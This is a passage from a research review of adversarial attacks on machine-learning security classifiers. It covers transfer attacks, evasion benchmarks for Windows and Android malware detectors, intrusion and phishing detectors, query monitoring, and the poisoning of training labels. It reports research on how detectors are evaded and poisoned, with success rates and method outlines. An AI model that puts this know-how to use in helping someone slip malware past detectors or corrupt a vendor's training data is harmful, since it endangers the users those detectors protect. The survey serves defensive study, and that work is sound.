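The team also attacked two commercially hosted models that they could query but not inspect. They first had the target model label 100 images and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then shifted the images in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, asked the target for new labels and repeated the process. After 800 queries, images built against a logistic regression substitute fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. Amazon's documentation showed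 that its service also used logistic regression, which probably helped the attack. Retraining the Google model on the altered images did not protect it, as a new attack still succeeded 94.2% of the time.

Decision trees were hard to copy in this way. After ten rounds, a neural network substitute agreed with the tree on only 48% of test images, compared with 77% to 83% for the other model classes. But this gave the tree little protection, because it was the easiest model to fool with images made to fool other models.

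Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when transfer should succeed. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss on an input and $\hat{\ell}$ the substitute's. An attacker who makes a small change of length $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient raises the target's loss by about $\varepsilon\,\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell/\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|$. With full knowledge of the target, the attacker would follow its own gradient and raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|$. Dividing the first by the second gives

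$$R = \frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|\,\|\nabla\ell\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If they are 60 degrees apart, the transferred attack does half the damage of a direct one. The size of the target's gradient sets how much damage any small change can do. Transfer also depends on how much the substitute's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample, because an attack that exploits a quirk of one training set may fail elsewhere.

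To test this, the team trained a simple and a complex version of each class. Among the models the team could attack through gradients, the simple versions were harder to evade and made better substitutes. The pattern held for Android malware described by 5,000 on/off features, where the attacker could only add features. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) later linked simplicity to smoothness in image networks. It argues that a complex model has many local optima, which make the loss the attacker follows more erratic.

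Demontis and colleagues found that small changes built against other models often fooled random forests, even though random forests have no gradients. They examined the trees to see why. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changed the answer by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Training picks thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black (0) in one class, its threshold can be close to 0. An attack that slightly changes nearly every pixel will probably cross some threshold on every path through the tree. Trees should therefore do better when the attacker can change only some of the features.

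### Thirty malware detectors

For EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on the same set of about 600,000 Windows programs, all from 2017 or earlier. One is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble that uses the EMBER features, a published set of measurements covering a program's headers, sections, imported functions, bytes and text strings. Five are neural networks that work without engineered features. Four of these read raw bytes, up to 2,000,000 for MalConv, 512,000 each for AvastConv and NGramConv, and 102,400 for BBDnn. The fifth, ResNet18, treats the program as a 256-by-256-pixel greyscale image. The other 24 detectors are certified versions of the four byte-reading networks, six for each, built with the smoothing methods described earlier.

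The team modified 5,000 unpacked programs using three attacks, none of which changes what a program does. FullDOS overwrites most of a header that Windows keeps only for compatibility with old software. Content shift inserts bytes between the headers and the first section, in multiples of up to 4,096. GAMMA copies up to 50 sections of data from harmless programs into the malware, which can add megabytes. For each attack, a genetic algorithm produced ten variants at a time, used the target's responses to choose which to develop further, and stopped after at most 500 queries.

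The robustness score summarises how detection falls as the attacks get larger. Let $DR(\varepsilon)$ be the share of altered programs that the detector still catches when the attacker has changed up to $\varepsilon$ bytes. The score averages this share over all sizes up to the largest change in the benchmark:

$$R = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} DR(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

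A detector that caught every altered program would score 1. The score is averaged over attack size in bytes, so large attacks dominate it. If $\varepsilon_{\max}$ were 4 million bytes, attacks of up to 4,096 bytes would account for about 0.1% of the score. The score therefore mainly measures resistance to GAMMA, and a detector could do badly against small edits with little effect on its score.

A separate drift score measures how well a detector classifies newer programs that nobody has altered to evade it. It uses F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Ponte and colleagues computed F1 for each period between January 2019 and April 2022 and weighted it by the number of programs in that period. The latest period holds 18,864 of roughly 43,500 programs, so it gets 43% of the weight. The dates come from the files themselves, and malware authors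 can forge them.

| Detector | Input | F1 on test set | Robustness | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| BBDnn | 102,400 bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| BBDnn, certified by random deletion | 102,400 bytes | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| BBDnn, certified by fixed-size chunks | 102,400 bytes | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| MalConv | 2,000,000 bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
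| NGramConv | 512,000 bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| AvastConv | 512,000 bytes | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 | Greyscale picture | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

MalConv and the boosted trees perform equally well on the ordinary test set, but MalConv has a robustness score of 0.18 and the boosted trees have a score of 0.80. The drift scores do not predict robustness either. NGramConv ranked second on drift and close to last on robustness. ResNet18 failed even against FullDOS and content shift, the weakest attacks in the benchmark.

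BBDnn nearly matches the tree models without any engineered features, but part of its score may come from reading only the first 100 KB of a file. Much of what GAMMA adds can land beyond that point, where it has no effect on BBDnn. An attacker who knew this would concentrate on the start of the file. Window length isn't the only thing that affects the scores, though, because MalConv reads about four times as much as NGramConv and AvastConv and still scores higher than both.

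Certification lowered BBDnn's robustness from 0.79 to between 0.45 and 0.62, depending on the method, and also lowered MalConv's. It raised AvastConv's, but only to 0.19 at best. Ponte and colleagues suspect that the harmless material GAMMA adds outvotes the malware, which the certificates don't rule out for changes this large.

The team also gave the certified models an easier test, using only programs altered to fool other models (transferred attacks), because attacking the certified models directly would have taken too much computation. Their scores are therefore probably too high. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) shows how large such an error can be on a dataset of phishing web addresses. A boosted tree ensemble caught 46.6% of the phishing addresses under the most damaging transferred attack but only 16.3% under a direct one.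 For a random forest, the figures were 76.3% and 48.3%. One neural network, TabICL, did slightly worse under a transferred attack than under a direct one, so no fixed adjustment would correct the certified models' scores.

Ponte and colleagues credit the trees' better results to the engineered features. EXE-Bench can't confirm this, because its only tree ensemble is also its only detector with engineered features. Separating the effect of the features from that of the model would take an experiment that varies each independently.

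### The same models with different features

Gimenez and colleagues trained six models twice, once on the thousands of EMBER features and once on 40 hand-picked features. They chose features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find hard to reduce, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions, and signs of tampering, such as a removed signature. For each model and feature set, they took 200 malware samples that the model had caught and ran eight attacks on each, for up to 60 seconds per attack. The table gives the share of samples for which every attack failed and the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

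| Model | AUC, EMBER | Robust, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robust, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

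Switching to the 40 features made every model more robust, by at least 17.5 percentage points. On the EMBER features, the five models other than nearest neighbours differed by at most 10.5 points. With 200 samples each, a gap of about eight points between two models could be due to chance. For these five, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of model.

On the EMBER features, nearest neighbours failed on every sample, while every other model withstood the attacks on at least 71.5%. This is probably because distance depends on all the features, including those that an attacker can inflate without limit. The class of model can therefore matter a great deal when the features are easy to change. On the 40 features, by contrast, all six models were within 6.5 points of each other.

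Expert design alone does not make features robust. Experts also designed the EMBER feature set, but boosted trees using it were at 75.0% here, although the same combination came first in EXE-Bench. Some EMBER features are proportions, such as how often each byte value occurs in the file's readable text, and an attacker can lower a proportion by adding other text. Robustness seems to depend on whether the attacker can change a feature's value in the direction that helps evade detection. BBDnn's score in EXE-Bench fits this explanation better than it fits the claim that detectors need engineered features, since BBDnn has none but ignores the part of the file where GAMMA can add the most.

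The near-perfect figures for the 40 features warrant some caution, because Gimenez and colleagues picked features that common attack tools would struggle to change, then tested them with attacks of that kind. An attacker with the source code could remove imports or merge sections. Because the 60-second limit restricts time and not queries, a slow detector also faces fewer attempts than a fast one. The limit is short, too, and longer searches can change the results considerably. When Djilani and colleagues lengthened their search from 50 to 200 rounds, the share of phishing addresses that two of their models still caught fell by more than half.

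The 40 features also made detection worse, lowering AUC by 1.6 points for the random forest and 18.4 points for the monotonic neural network. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest on the 40 features the best compromise.

### Phishing addresses and network traffic

If features matter this much, the ranking of model classes should differ between kinds of data. Djilani and colleagues compared nine models on the phishing addresses, loan applications and records of intensive-care patients. Each phishing address has 63 features, and an altered address had to satisfy 14 rules about how those features fit together. The attack tried gradients first and then a genetic search, which also works on tree-based models.

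On the phishing data, the most robust model was STG, a neural network that learns to switch off unnecessary features. It caught 93.3% of phishing addresses before the attack and 56.9% afterwards. After the attack, the random forest caught 48.3%, boosted trees 16.3% and the weakest neural network 8.3%, so the best and worst models were both neural networks. STG also came first on the other two datasets, but on the hospital data the boosted trees did better than the forest, with 35.7% against 11.0%. The forest had recognised only 49.3% of the relevant hospital cases before the attack.

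Two 2026 studies of network intrusion detection reached opposite conclusions about tree-based models. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used more than 1.2 million traffic records from internet-connected devices. Their random forest was 99.98% accurate on ordinary traffic but 26.8% accurate after an attack that moved each feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation. A neural network was 95.5% accurate under the same attack and 85.4% accurate under a stronger one. They recommend neural networks for hostile settings.

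*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four detectors on a corrected version of a standard intrusion dataset, with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%. When an attacker could roughly double the value of a typical feature, the random forest and the boosted trees still detected 99.7% of attack traffic, compared with 90.9% for the convolutional network and 94.6% for the transformer. When the attacker could multiply that value by five, both tree ensembles stayed above 99%, while the convolutional network fell to 18.7% and the transformer to 66.7%.

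The strength of the attack can't explain the disagreement. Raj and colleagues attacked their forest only with examples built against the neural network, which is usually the weaker method, and the forest still collapsed. Zaro attacked the trees directly, including with a search that tries values on either side of the trees' thresholds. An exact solver of the kind Kantchelian and colleagues used on digits then confirmed the result. Even at the larger budget, no evasion existed within the permitted changes for at least 98.8% of the sampled attack flows against the forest and at least 99.3% against the boosted trees.

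A better explanation is that the attackers could change different features. Raj and colleagues let the attack alter all 30 features, which include the time of each flow, its port numbers and an identifier. A forest given the time can learn when each attack took place during the recording, and an attack that shifts every feature slightly also shifts the time. Zaro removed these fields and allowed changes to only 42 of the remaining 82 features, those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when. The victim's replies stayed fixed. Zaro also rounded counts back to whole numbers, which undoes many tiny changes. This fits the finding by Demontis and colleagues that an attacker who could change every feature slightly could easily cross the thresholds in their trees. Zaro suspects that many of the trees' splits use features the attacker couldn't change, but has not verified this.

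Neither study sent altered traffic over a network. Zaro found that at least 74% of the altered records broke an arithmetic rule that real traffic obeys, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Enforcing eight such rules during the attack barely changed the results for the tree-based models.

Zaro mainly asked whether robustness to altered attacks indicates that a detector will recognise new ones. Zaro retrained each detector with one family of attacks left out, then tested it on that family. Average detection across six families fell to 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2% for boosted trees, 25.8% for the convolutional network and 22.8% for the transformer. The two tree ensembles had been equally robust to altered attacks, but the random forest caught nearly twice as much unfamiliar traffic as the boosted trees. Chance also had a large effect. Across five training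 runs that differed only in random seed, the random forest caught more than 80% of an unseen kind of port scan in two runs and about a quarter in the other three.

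## Attacks on working programs, network traffic and web pages

Zaro and Raj and colleagues changed numbers in tables of measurements. A real attacker has to change the program, connection or web page that the numbers describe, and it still has to work afterwards.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* why programs are harder to alter than images. Any combination of pixel values is still a picture, but replacing a command that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte may crash it. The size of a change is also hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether replacing a file write with a file read is a smaller change than replacing it with a write to the Windows registry. A program can also take different paths depending on its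 input, and an alteration has to preserve the program's behavior on all of them. Rosenberg and colleagues think the difficulty of altering programs is a major reason why most research has targeted image models, even though malware authors have a much clearer motive to fool a classifier.

### Constraints on a real attack

The four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set out (permitted transformations, unchanged behaviour, plausibility and survival of preprocessing) turn this difficulty into an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with an object $z$, such as a malicious app, and looks for a sequence of permitted transformations $T$ that solves

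$$\min_{T}\; f_t(\varphi(T(z))) = f_t(x+\delta^*+\eta).$$

Here $f_t$ is again the margin of "malicious" over "benign", $x$ is the vector of original features, $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wants, and $\eta$ is the vector of side effects. The other three constraints limit the search. For example, survival of preprocessing requires that any preprocessing step $A$ leave the altered object unchanged, so $A(T(z))=T(z)$.

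According to Pierazzi and colleagues, one earlier attack on Windows malware failed the condition of surviving preprocessing. It inserted system calls that did nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file, and a defender could filter these out before running the model. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2025, Pierazzi and colleagues replace this condition with "absent artifacts".

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, use a detector with three on/off features to show how side effects can spoil an attack. Suppose it is linear, with weights of −0.5, 1 and 1, and that a malicious app has only the second feature. The attacker can make one change. Hiding the second feature looks best, because it should lower the score by 1, while adding the first would lower it by only 0.5. But if the code that hides the second feature also switches on the third, the score falls by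 1 and rises by 1. With one row for each feature and one column for each possible change, the calculation is

$$w^{\top}E = (-0.5,\;1,\;1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = (-0.5,\;0),$$

so the attacker should add the first feature. Pierazzi and colleagues thought attackers generally couldn't work out side effects like these in advance. Scano and colleagues found that they could for one well-known Android detector, where simple text matching showed which features each change would affect.

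Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects obey. Proving that no such feature-space attack exists therefore rules out real ones. For example, Zaro's exact solver found no way to evade the random forest for nearly all the sampled attack flows, so no real version of those flows within the same limits could evade it either. Those limits do not cover an attacker who can get the server to reply differently.

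A feature-space attack guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can set the features to any permitted values, as with the pixels of an image.

### Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their own attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which about 10% were malware. Their main target was Drebin, a linear model that records whether an app contains particular components, such as permissions and web addresses. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin with more even weights.

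One attack copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the copied code never runs. It assumed complete knowledge of the model. The test started with malicious apps that two detectors had caught, 5,330 by Drebin and 4,108 by Sec-SVM. Every app that was successfully altered evaded its detector, but this 100% success rate excludes apps on which the copying software failed. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

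Sec-SVM made the attacker change more features, but this took little extra effort because each copied piece brought many features with it. On measures such as app size, the apps that evaded Sec-SVM looked much like those that evaded Drebin. Counting features had therefore exaggerated how much protection the even weights gave. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites the work of Pierazzi and colleagues as explaining why feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what real attacks can achieve, but in this case counting features underestimated it.

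Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps still worked by installing and starting them on an emulator. Scano and colleagues consider this test too weak, because malicious code often runs in the background and can fail without any visible sign. They ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone, four minutes per pair, with the same simulated user actions, and compared the system functions the two versions called.

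They applied this test to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to three earlier attacks: the transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023). ADE produced no working files from their data, so they tested altered apps that ADE's developers had published.

| Attack | Built and installed | Ran without errors | Behaved as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
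| Transplantation, as published | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Only four of the published transplantation apps built successfully, all of them aimed at Drebin rather than Sec-SVM. For the twice-repaired version, the paper's text gives 38 working apps instead of 32. Much of the failure came from software faults, so it doesn't refute the idea of transplantation, but it does mean that the earlier success rates counted many apps that would have been useless to a criminal. DroidBreaker's measured success rate was 92%, but with only 50 apps tested, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

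DroidBreaker adds or disguises individual app components, such as a permission, a web address or a system call, after discarding any change that stops the app from building. With full knowledge of the model, it evaded Drebin by changing one feature on average and Sec-SVM by changing 6.2. The altered apps grew by 0.17%, compared with about 24% for transplantation.

Scano and colleagues then gave the attacker only the detector's score, with at most 40 queries and 300 changes per app. They altered 100 malicious apps from 2018 and 100 from 2020–2022. After ten queries, DroidBreaker had evaded the detectors in 96% of attempts on the older apps and 85% on the newer ones, compared with 69% and 11% for AdvDroidZero. APIGraph, which groups related system functions, was the hardest detector to evade. On the newer apps, DroidBreaker evaded it 66% of the time after ten queries and 85% after 40.

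Adjusting for apps that stopped working lowers DroidBreaker's average on the newer apps from 85% to about 78%, and AdvDroidZero's best result on them, reached after 40 queries, from 31% to about 18%. These adjustments assume that apps that evade detection break as often as the others.

### Windows programs

Early results for Windows malware vary so much that a single success rate is weak evidence of a detector's robustness. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) collects success rates from 8.4% to almost 100% against MalConv, the byte-reading network from EXE-Bench. Which detector is easier to evade also differs between attacks. A 2024 attack evaded boosted trees 53.8% of the time and MalConv only 11.4%. MERLIN, a 2022 attack, evaded MalConv nearly always and a detector based on the EMBER features 80% of the time.

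Gradient attacks do badly when the attacker has to produce a real file. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), such an attack evaded the researchers' stand-in detector only 0.3% of the time. Adding two sections of data from harmless programs raised the evasion rate to 39.0% and made the files 392 KB larger on average. Adding two entries to the list of system functions that a program imports gave a rate of only 2.9%. Combining the two changes gave 34.5%, less than the sections alone, so more changes don't always help. The highest rate, 50.8%, required eight added sections and eight added imports.

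Limits on file size can rule out many such attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) lets a file grow by at most 5%, or 50 KB for a one-megabyte program, though real malware authors face no such limit.

*PhantomCall* (2026) adds functions to malware that run but do nothing useful, which changes the map of calls between functions. The attacker sees the detector's score but not its workings. The researchers used malware collected in 2025 that each detector had caught, and excluded files compressed or encrypted to hide their contents. The detector MalGraph examines both the structure within functions and the calls between them, while SAFE+GNN uses only the map of calls. The table compares the version of PhantomCall that performed best on most of the tests with MalGuise, an earlier attack that rearranges code without adding functions.

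| Detector | False-positive rate | Malware samples | Evaded by MalGuise | Evaded by PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.1% | 559 | 100% | 100% |
| MalConv | 1% | 3,662 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| MalGraph | 0.1% | 2,605 | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| MalGraph | 1% | 3,234 | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% | 97.4% |
| SAFE+GNN | 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 85.0% |

SAFE+GNN would have looked very robust in a test that used only MalGuise, because it ignores most of what MalGuise changes. A new attack that altered the map of calls defeated it. The new attack's speed ranged from 1,234 successful files an hour against MalConv to nine an hour against SAFE+GNN at the 1% setting. Retraining the detectors on attacked files cut the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%.

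A modified file that evades detection may no longer work. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes between a file with a valid format, a file that runs, and a file that still carries out its original malicious actions. *PhantomCall* tested for those actions in an isolated environment and found that 86% to 97% of the evasive files kept their behaviour, depending on the detector and threshold. Even the lowest evasion rate combined with the lowest working rate would leave about 73% of the original samples both undetected and functional.

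Such tests can also count a working program as broken. *Tarallo* (2025) attacked detectors that watch what a program does while it runs, and found the original behaviour in 89% of the altered samples. Some of the differences in the other 11% may have been random, because the same program doesn't always make the same system calls twice. Running the original several times shows how much its behaviour varies without any alteration.

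### Network traffic

An attacker on a network controls only part of what a detector measures. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) divides the features into three groups. The attacker can set some directly, such as the number of packets sent, and can influence others by repeating some behaviour across many connections. The remote machine or the network determines the rest. Zaro applied a similar rule.

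Suppose an attacker sends 100 packets of 60 bytes in two seconds, and the server answers with 100 packets of 1,000 bytes. The average packet is 530 bytes. If the attacker doubles the size of every packet sent, the average rises only to 560 bytes, less than 6%, because the server's replies account for most of the bytes. A researcher editing a table of features could simply double the average.

The features are also tied to one another. Spreading the same packets over twice the time halves the bytes per second, but it also halves the packets per second, lengthens the gaps between packets and slows the attack. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) adds that careless changes to port numbers or protocol flags can break the connection or trigger other security tools.

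Researchers have tried to build such limits into feature-space attacks. *NetDiffuser* (2026) changes only features that it classifies as relatively independent, such as the length of the shortest packet in each direction. These features are not fully independent, though, since padding the shortest packet also increases the total number of bytes and the average packet size.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) instead moves each attack record in a straight line towards the average record of normal traffic. It keeps counts whole and non-negative, leaves the protocol fields alone and never lets retransmitted bytes exceed total bytes. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might still be unable to send the resulting traffic. The rules also don't check whether the attack would still do damage. If a flood of 10,000 packets moved 70% of the way towards a normal connection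 of 20 packets, about 3,000 packets would remain, which the target might easily handle.

Some attacks change the packets themselves. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes one that alters the timing of malicious traffic and inserts extra packets. Its attacker knows how the detector computes its features but has no access to the model. Another attack, ETA, sends no queries to the target and relies on transfer from other models, choosing features that matter to several kinds of model. Both attacks need training data that resembles the victim's traffic, which may be hard to get for an attacker who has not yet broken into the network. These requirements and the attacker's limited control over a flow make intrusion detectors harder to evade in practice than feature-space results suggest.

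### Phishing pages

Web pages are easier to alter than programs because very different HTML, the code that describes a page, can look the same in a browser. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) used this to attack a published set of phishing detectors. Its search altered the HTML step by step, kept whichever version scored best, and completely evaded the detectors with 30 queries. The attack can make 16 kinds of change, according to *PhishLang* (2024), all of which preserve the page's appearance and malicious purpose.

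Whether a change works depends on what the detector analyzes. One of the 16 changes adds a fake favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. This has no effect on PhishLang's own detector, which doesn't analyze favicons.

A detector can also use information that is harder for the attacker to change. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) detects phishing pages placed on hacked legitimate websites. It compares the HTML and appearance of a suspicious page with those of other pages on the same site. On more than 5,500 real pages, it caught over 99% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the legitimate ones.

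It also withstood deliberate changes to the HTML, probably because a fake bank page on a bakery's website still looks out of place. But it covers only hacked websites, and Corona and colleagues tested it six years before the 30-query attack appeared.

### The dispute over access and queries

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers assume attackers have too much knowledge and access. Reviewers expect a defence to withstand an attacker who knows all about it and can query it without limit, but they rarely require attack papers to explain how anyone would get that access or use it unnoticed.

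Their main example is a published attack on a hospital system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who hides one improper access among others chosen as cover. This attacker knows the detection model fully and has some or all of the week's access records. With all the records, the attack hid 77% of the improper accesses and all of the cover accesses. With 30% of the records, it hid 70% and 25%.

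Even 30% would be about 24,700 accesses, and Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see only about 140 in a week. An IT employee could see more but might be able to bypass the detector altogether.

They also measured how easily the queries can be detected, using models that classify small images. Without monitoring, a white-box and a black-box attack each succeeded in all 100 trials against an adversarially trained model. The white-box attack took 21 queries on average and the black-box attack took 72. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if it nearly matched any of them. With the monitor, the white-box attack succeeded before detection in only seven trials and the black-box attack in 13.

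Inserting 35 rounds of ordinary queries between attack rounds raised these figures to 25 and 23, and with wider gaps the attacker succeeded almost every time. But this takes far more queries, and an attacker who underestimates the monitor's memory sets off the alarm.

This objection only partly applies to attacks that need few queries. DroidBreaker needed ten queries for most apps and the phishing attack needed 30, while some attacks on images use thousands. But both still send a series of similar items to the detector, which a monitor might notice if it can recognise altered versions of the same app or page. DroidBreaker also relies on a numerical score, and many products give only a verdict.

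*Security Theater* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) showed that a model's verdicts alone can give an attacker enough feedback to evade it when the attack changes feature values directly. The attacker knew which features the model used but not its type or training data, and evaded detection more than 95% of the time on average across ten datasets, three of them from cybersecurity. However, the attack aimed to produce any item that the model would accept, and the researchers did not have to turn the results into working malware or spam.

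Query monitoring can help protect a detector that runs only on the vendor's servers, but it does nothing against an attacker who tests files on a disconnected copy of the product or on a substitute model. The harder part for such an attacker is keeping the malware working, which the best recent attacks on Android and Windows programs usually do.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a military study from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider the attacker's knowledge separately from the difficulty of delivering the attack. They attacked an image classifier that was 73% accurate on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

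Zhang and colleagues designed patterned patches to hide a jeep from three models that detect objects in aerial images. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when inserted digitally. But when the team printed them and filmed the jeep from a drone, the patches stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Even an attack that worked on 99% of video frames would leave the vehicle visible about once every 3.3 seconds. The team concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

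A malware detector usually receives exactly the bytes the attacker sends, so malware authors don't face the camera problem. Network attackers fall between these two cases, since they choose what their own machines transmit but not how the network delays it or how the victim's server replies.

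## Experiments on poisoned training data

Malware authors who rely on evasion have to alter every file they want to get past a detector. Poisoning takes more work at the start, but corrupting a single training run can let many files through later.

Vendors keep retraining their detectors on files from outsiders because new malware appears too fast for analysts to label by hand. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* cites an estimate of about 560,000 new samples a day. The labels often come from outsiders too. On the public platform VirusTotal, more than 70 antivirus engines scan each uploaded file, and dataset builders usually count a file as malicious once enough engines flag it.

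An attacker who poisons training data may want to make the model less accurate overall, make it misclassify one chosen file, or make it accept any file that contains a trigger. Each aim requires a different kind of poisoned data, and which class of model is most resistant also depends on the aim.

### Lowering accuracy overall

The simplest method is label flipping, which gives training examples the wrong label. In a linear model, every training example affects the weights. If harmless apps that send text messages are labeled "malicious", the weight on sending texts rises, and so do the scores of other harmless apps that send texts. The defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and some malware then falls below it. In a decision tree, each leaf takes the majority label of its training examples, so correct labels outvote a few scattered false ones, and combining many trees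 further reduces the effect of the errors. A neural network can bend its decision boundary around individual false labels.

Kegelmeyer showed in 2017 that the effect of flipping labels depends heavily on which ones the attacker flips. The example used an ensemble of decision trees and 500 product-inspection records from Sandia National Laboratories' research, each marked pass or fail. When the flips were random, accuracy on new data held up until nearly 200 labels were wrong. But accuracy in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of its training data, fell steadily, so a defender relying on it might have abandoned a model that still worked.

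A second attack grouped similar records and flipped the labels of whole groups. With 100 labels flipped, accuracy on new data fell to about 60%, while cross-validation still gave about 90%. Because similar records were mislabeled together, the trees learned the false labels as a real pattern, and the records held back for testing were mislabeled in the same way. Cross-validation can overstate accuracy in this way whenever the test records come from the same poisoned source, although an attacker would rarely control a fifth of a vendor's labels.

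*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) compared several classes of model trained on about 32,000 Android apps, half of them malware. The researchers labelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malicious and retrained the models. The table shows the share of malware each model still caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The random forest used features from each app's map of function calls, and the other models used Drebin's features.

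| Model | No poison | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Boosted trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| Random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

The tree ensembles lost little. The damage was worse at a stricter threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate with 10% of the training data poisoned, the neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 6.2% and the boosted trees' from 85.2% to 76.8%. But Lan and colleagues flipped labels at random, which was also the attack that Kegelmeyer's trees handled best.

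*Gray-Box Poisoning* tested the opposite error, labelling malware as benign, on boosted trees for Windows programs. When mislabelled files made up 2.85% of the training data, the detection rate fell from 94.7% to 86.0%. That drop overstates the harm, because the retrained model also had a higher threshold, and its false-positive rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, barely changed. When the same files were labelled correctly, performance stayed stable.

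### Misjudging one chosen file

An attacker can make a model misclassify a single file by adding mislabelled near-copies of it to the training data. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok's Android app, using slightly altered versions of its feature list, all labelled as malware. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training data, were enough for the linear model and both kinds of tree ensemble to flag the real app as malware in every run at a 1% false-positive rate. The neural network flagged it in 80% of runs.

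At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the results differed by type of model. The linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies in the training data. Boosted trees flagged it in 30% of runs with ten copies, 80% with 100 and all of them with 500. Random forests flagged it in 80% or 90% of runs with only five copies, depending on the features. The neural network flagged it in 20% to 60% of runs, with no clear trend.

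Boosted trees can give a small region around one app its own label, whereas a linear model can only raise the weights of the app's features, which also affects other apps that share them. The flexibility that helped boosted trees keep their overall accuracy therefore seems to have made it easier to poison them into misclassifying one app at the strict threshold.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, added mislabelled near-copies of 30 malicious and 30 harmless real Windows files to the training data of eight detectors. With 100 copies of each file, the detectors misjudged the unmodified originals 92.1% of the time on average. With five copies of each, they misjudged them 56.3% of the time. Average F1 on other files never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the attack.

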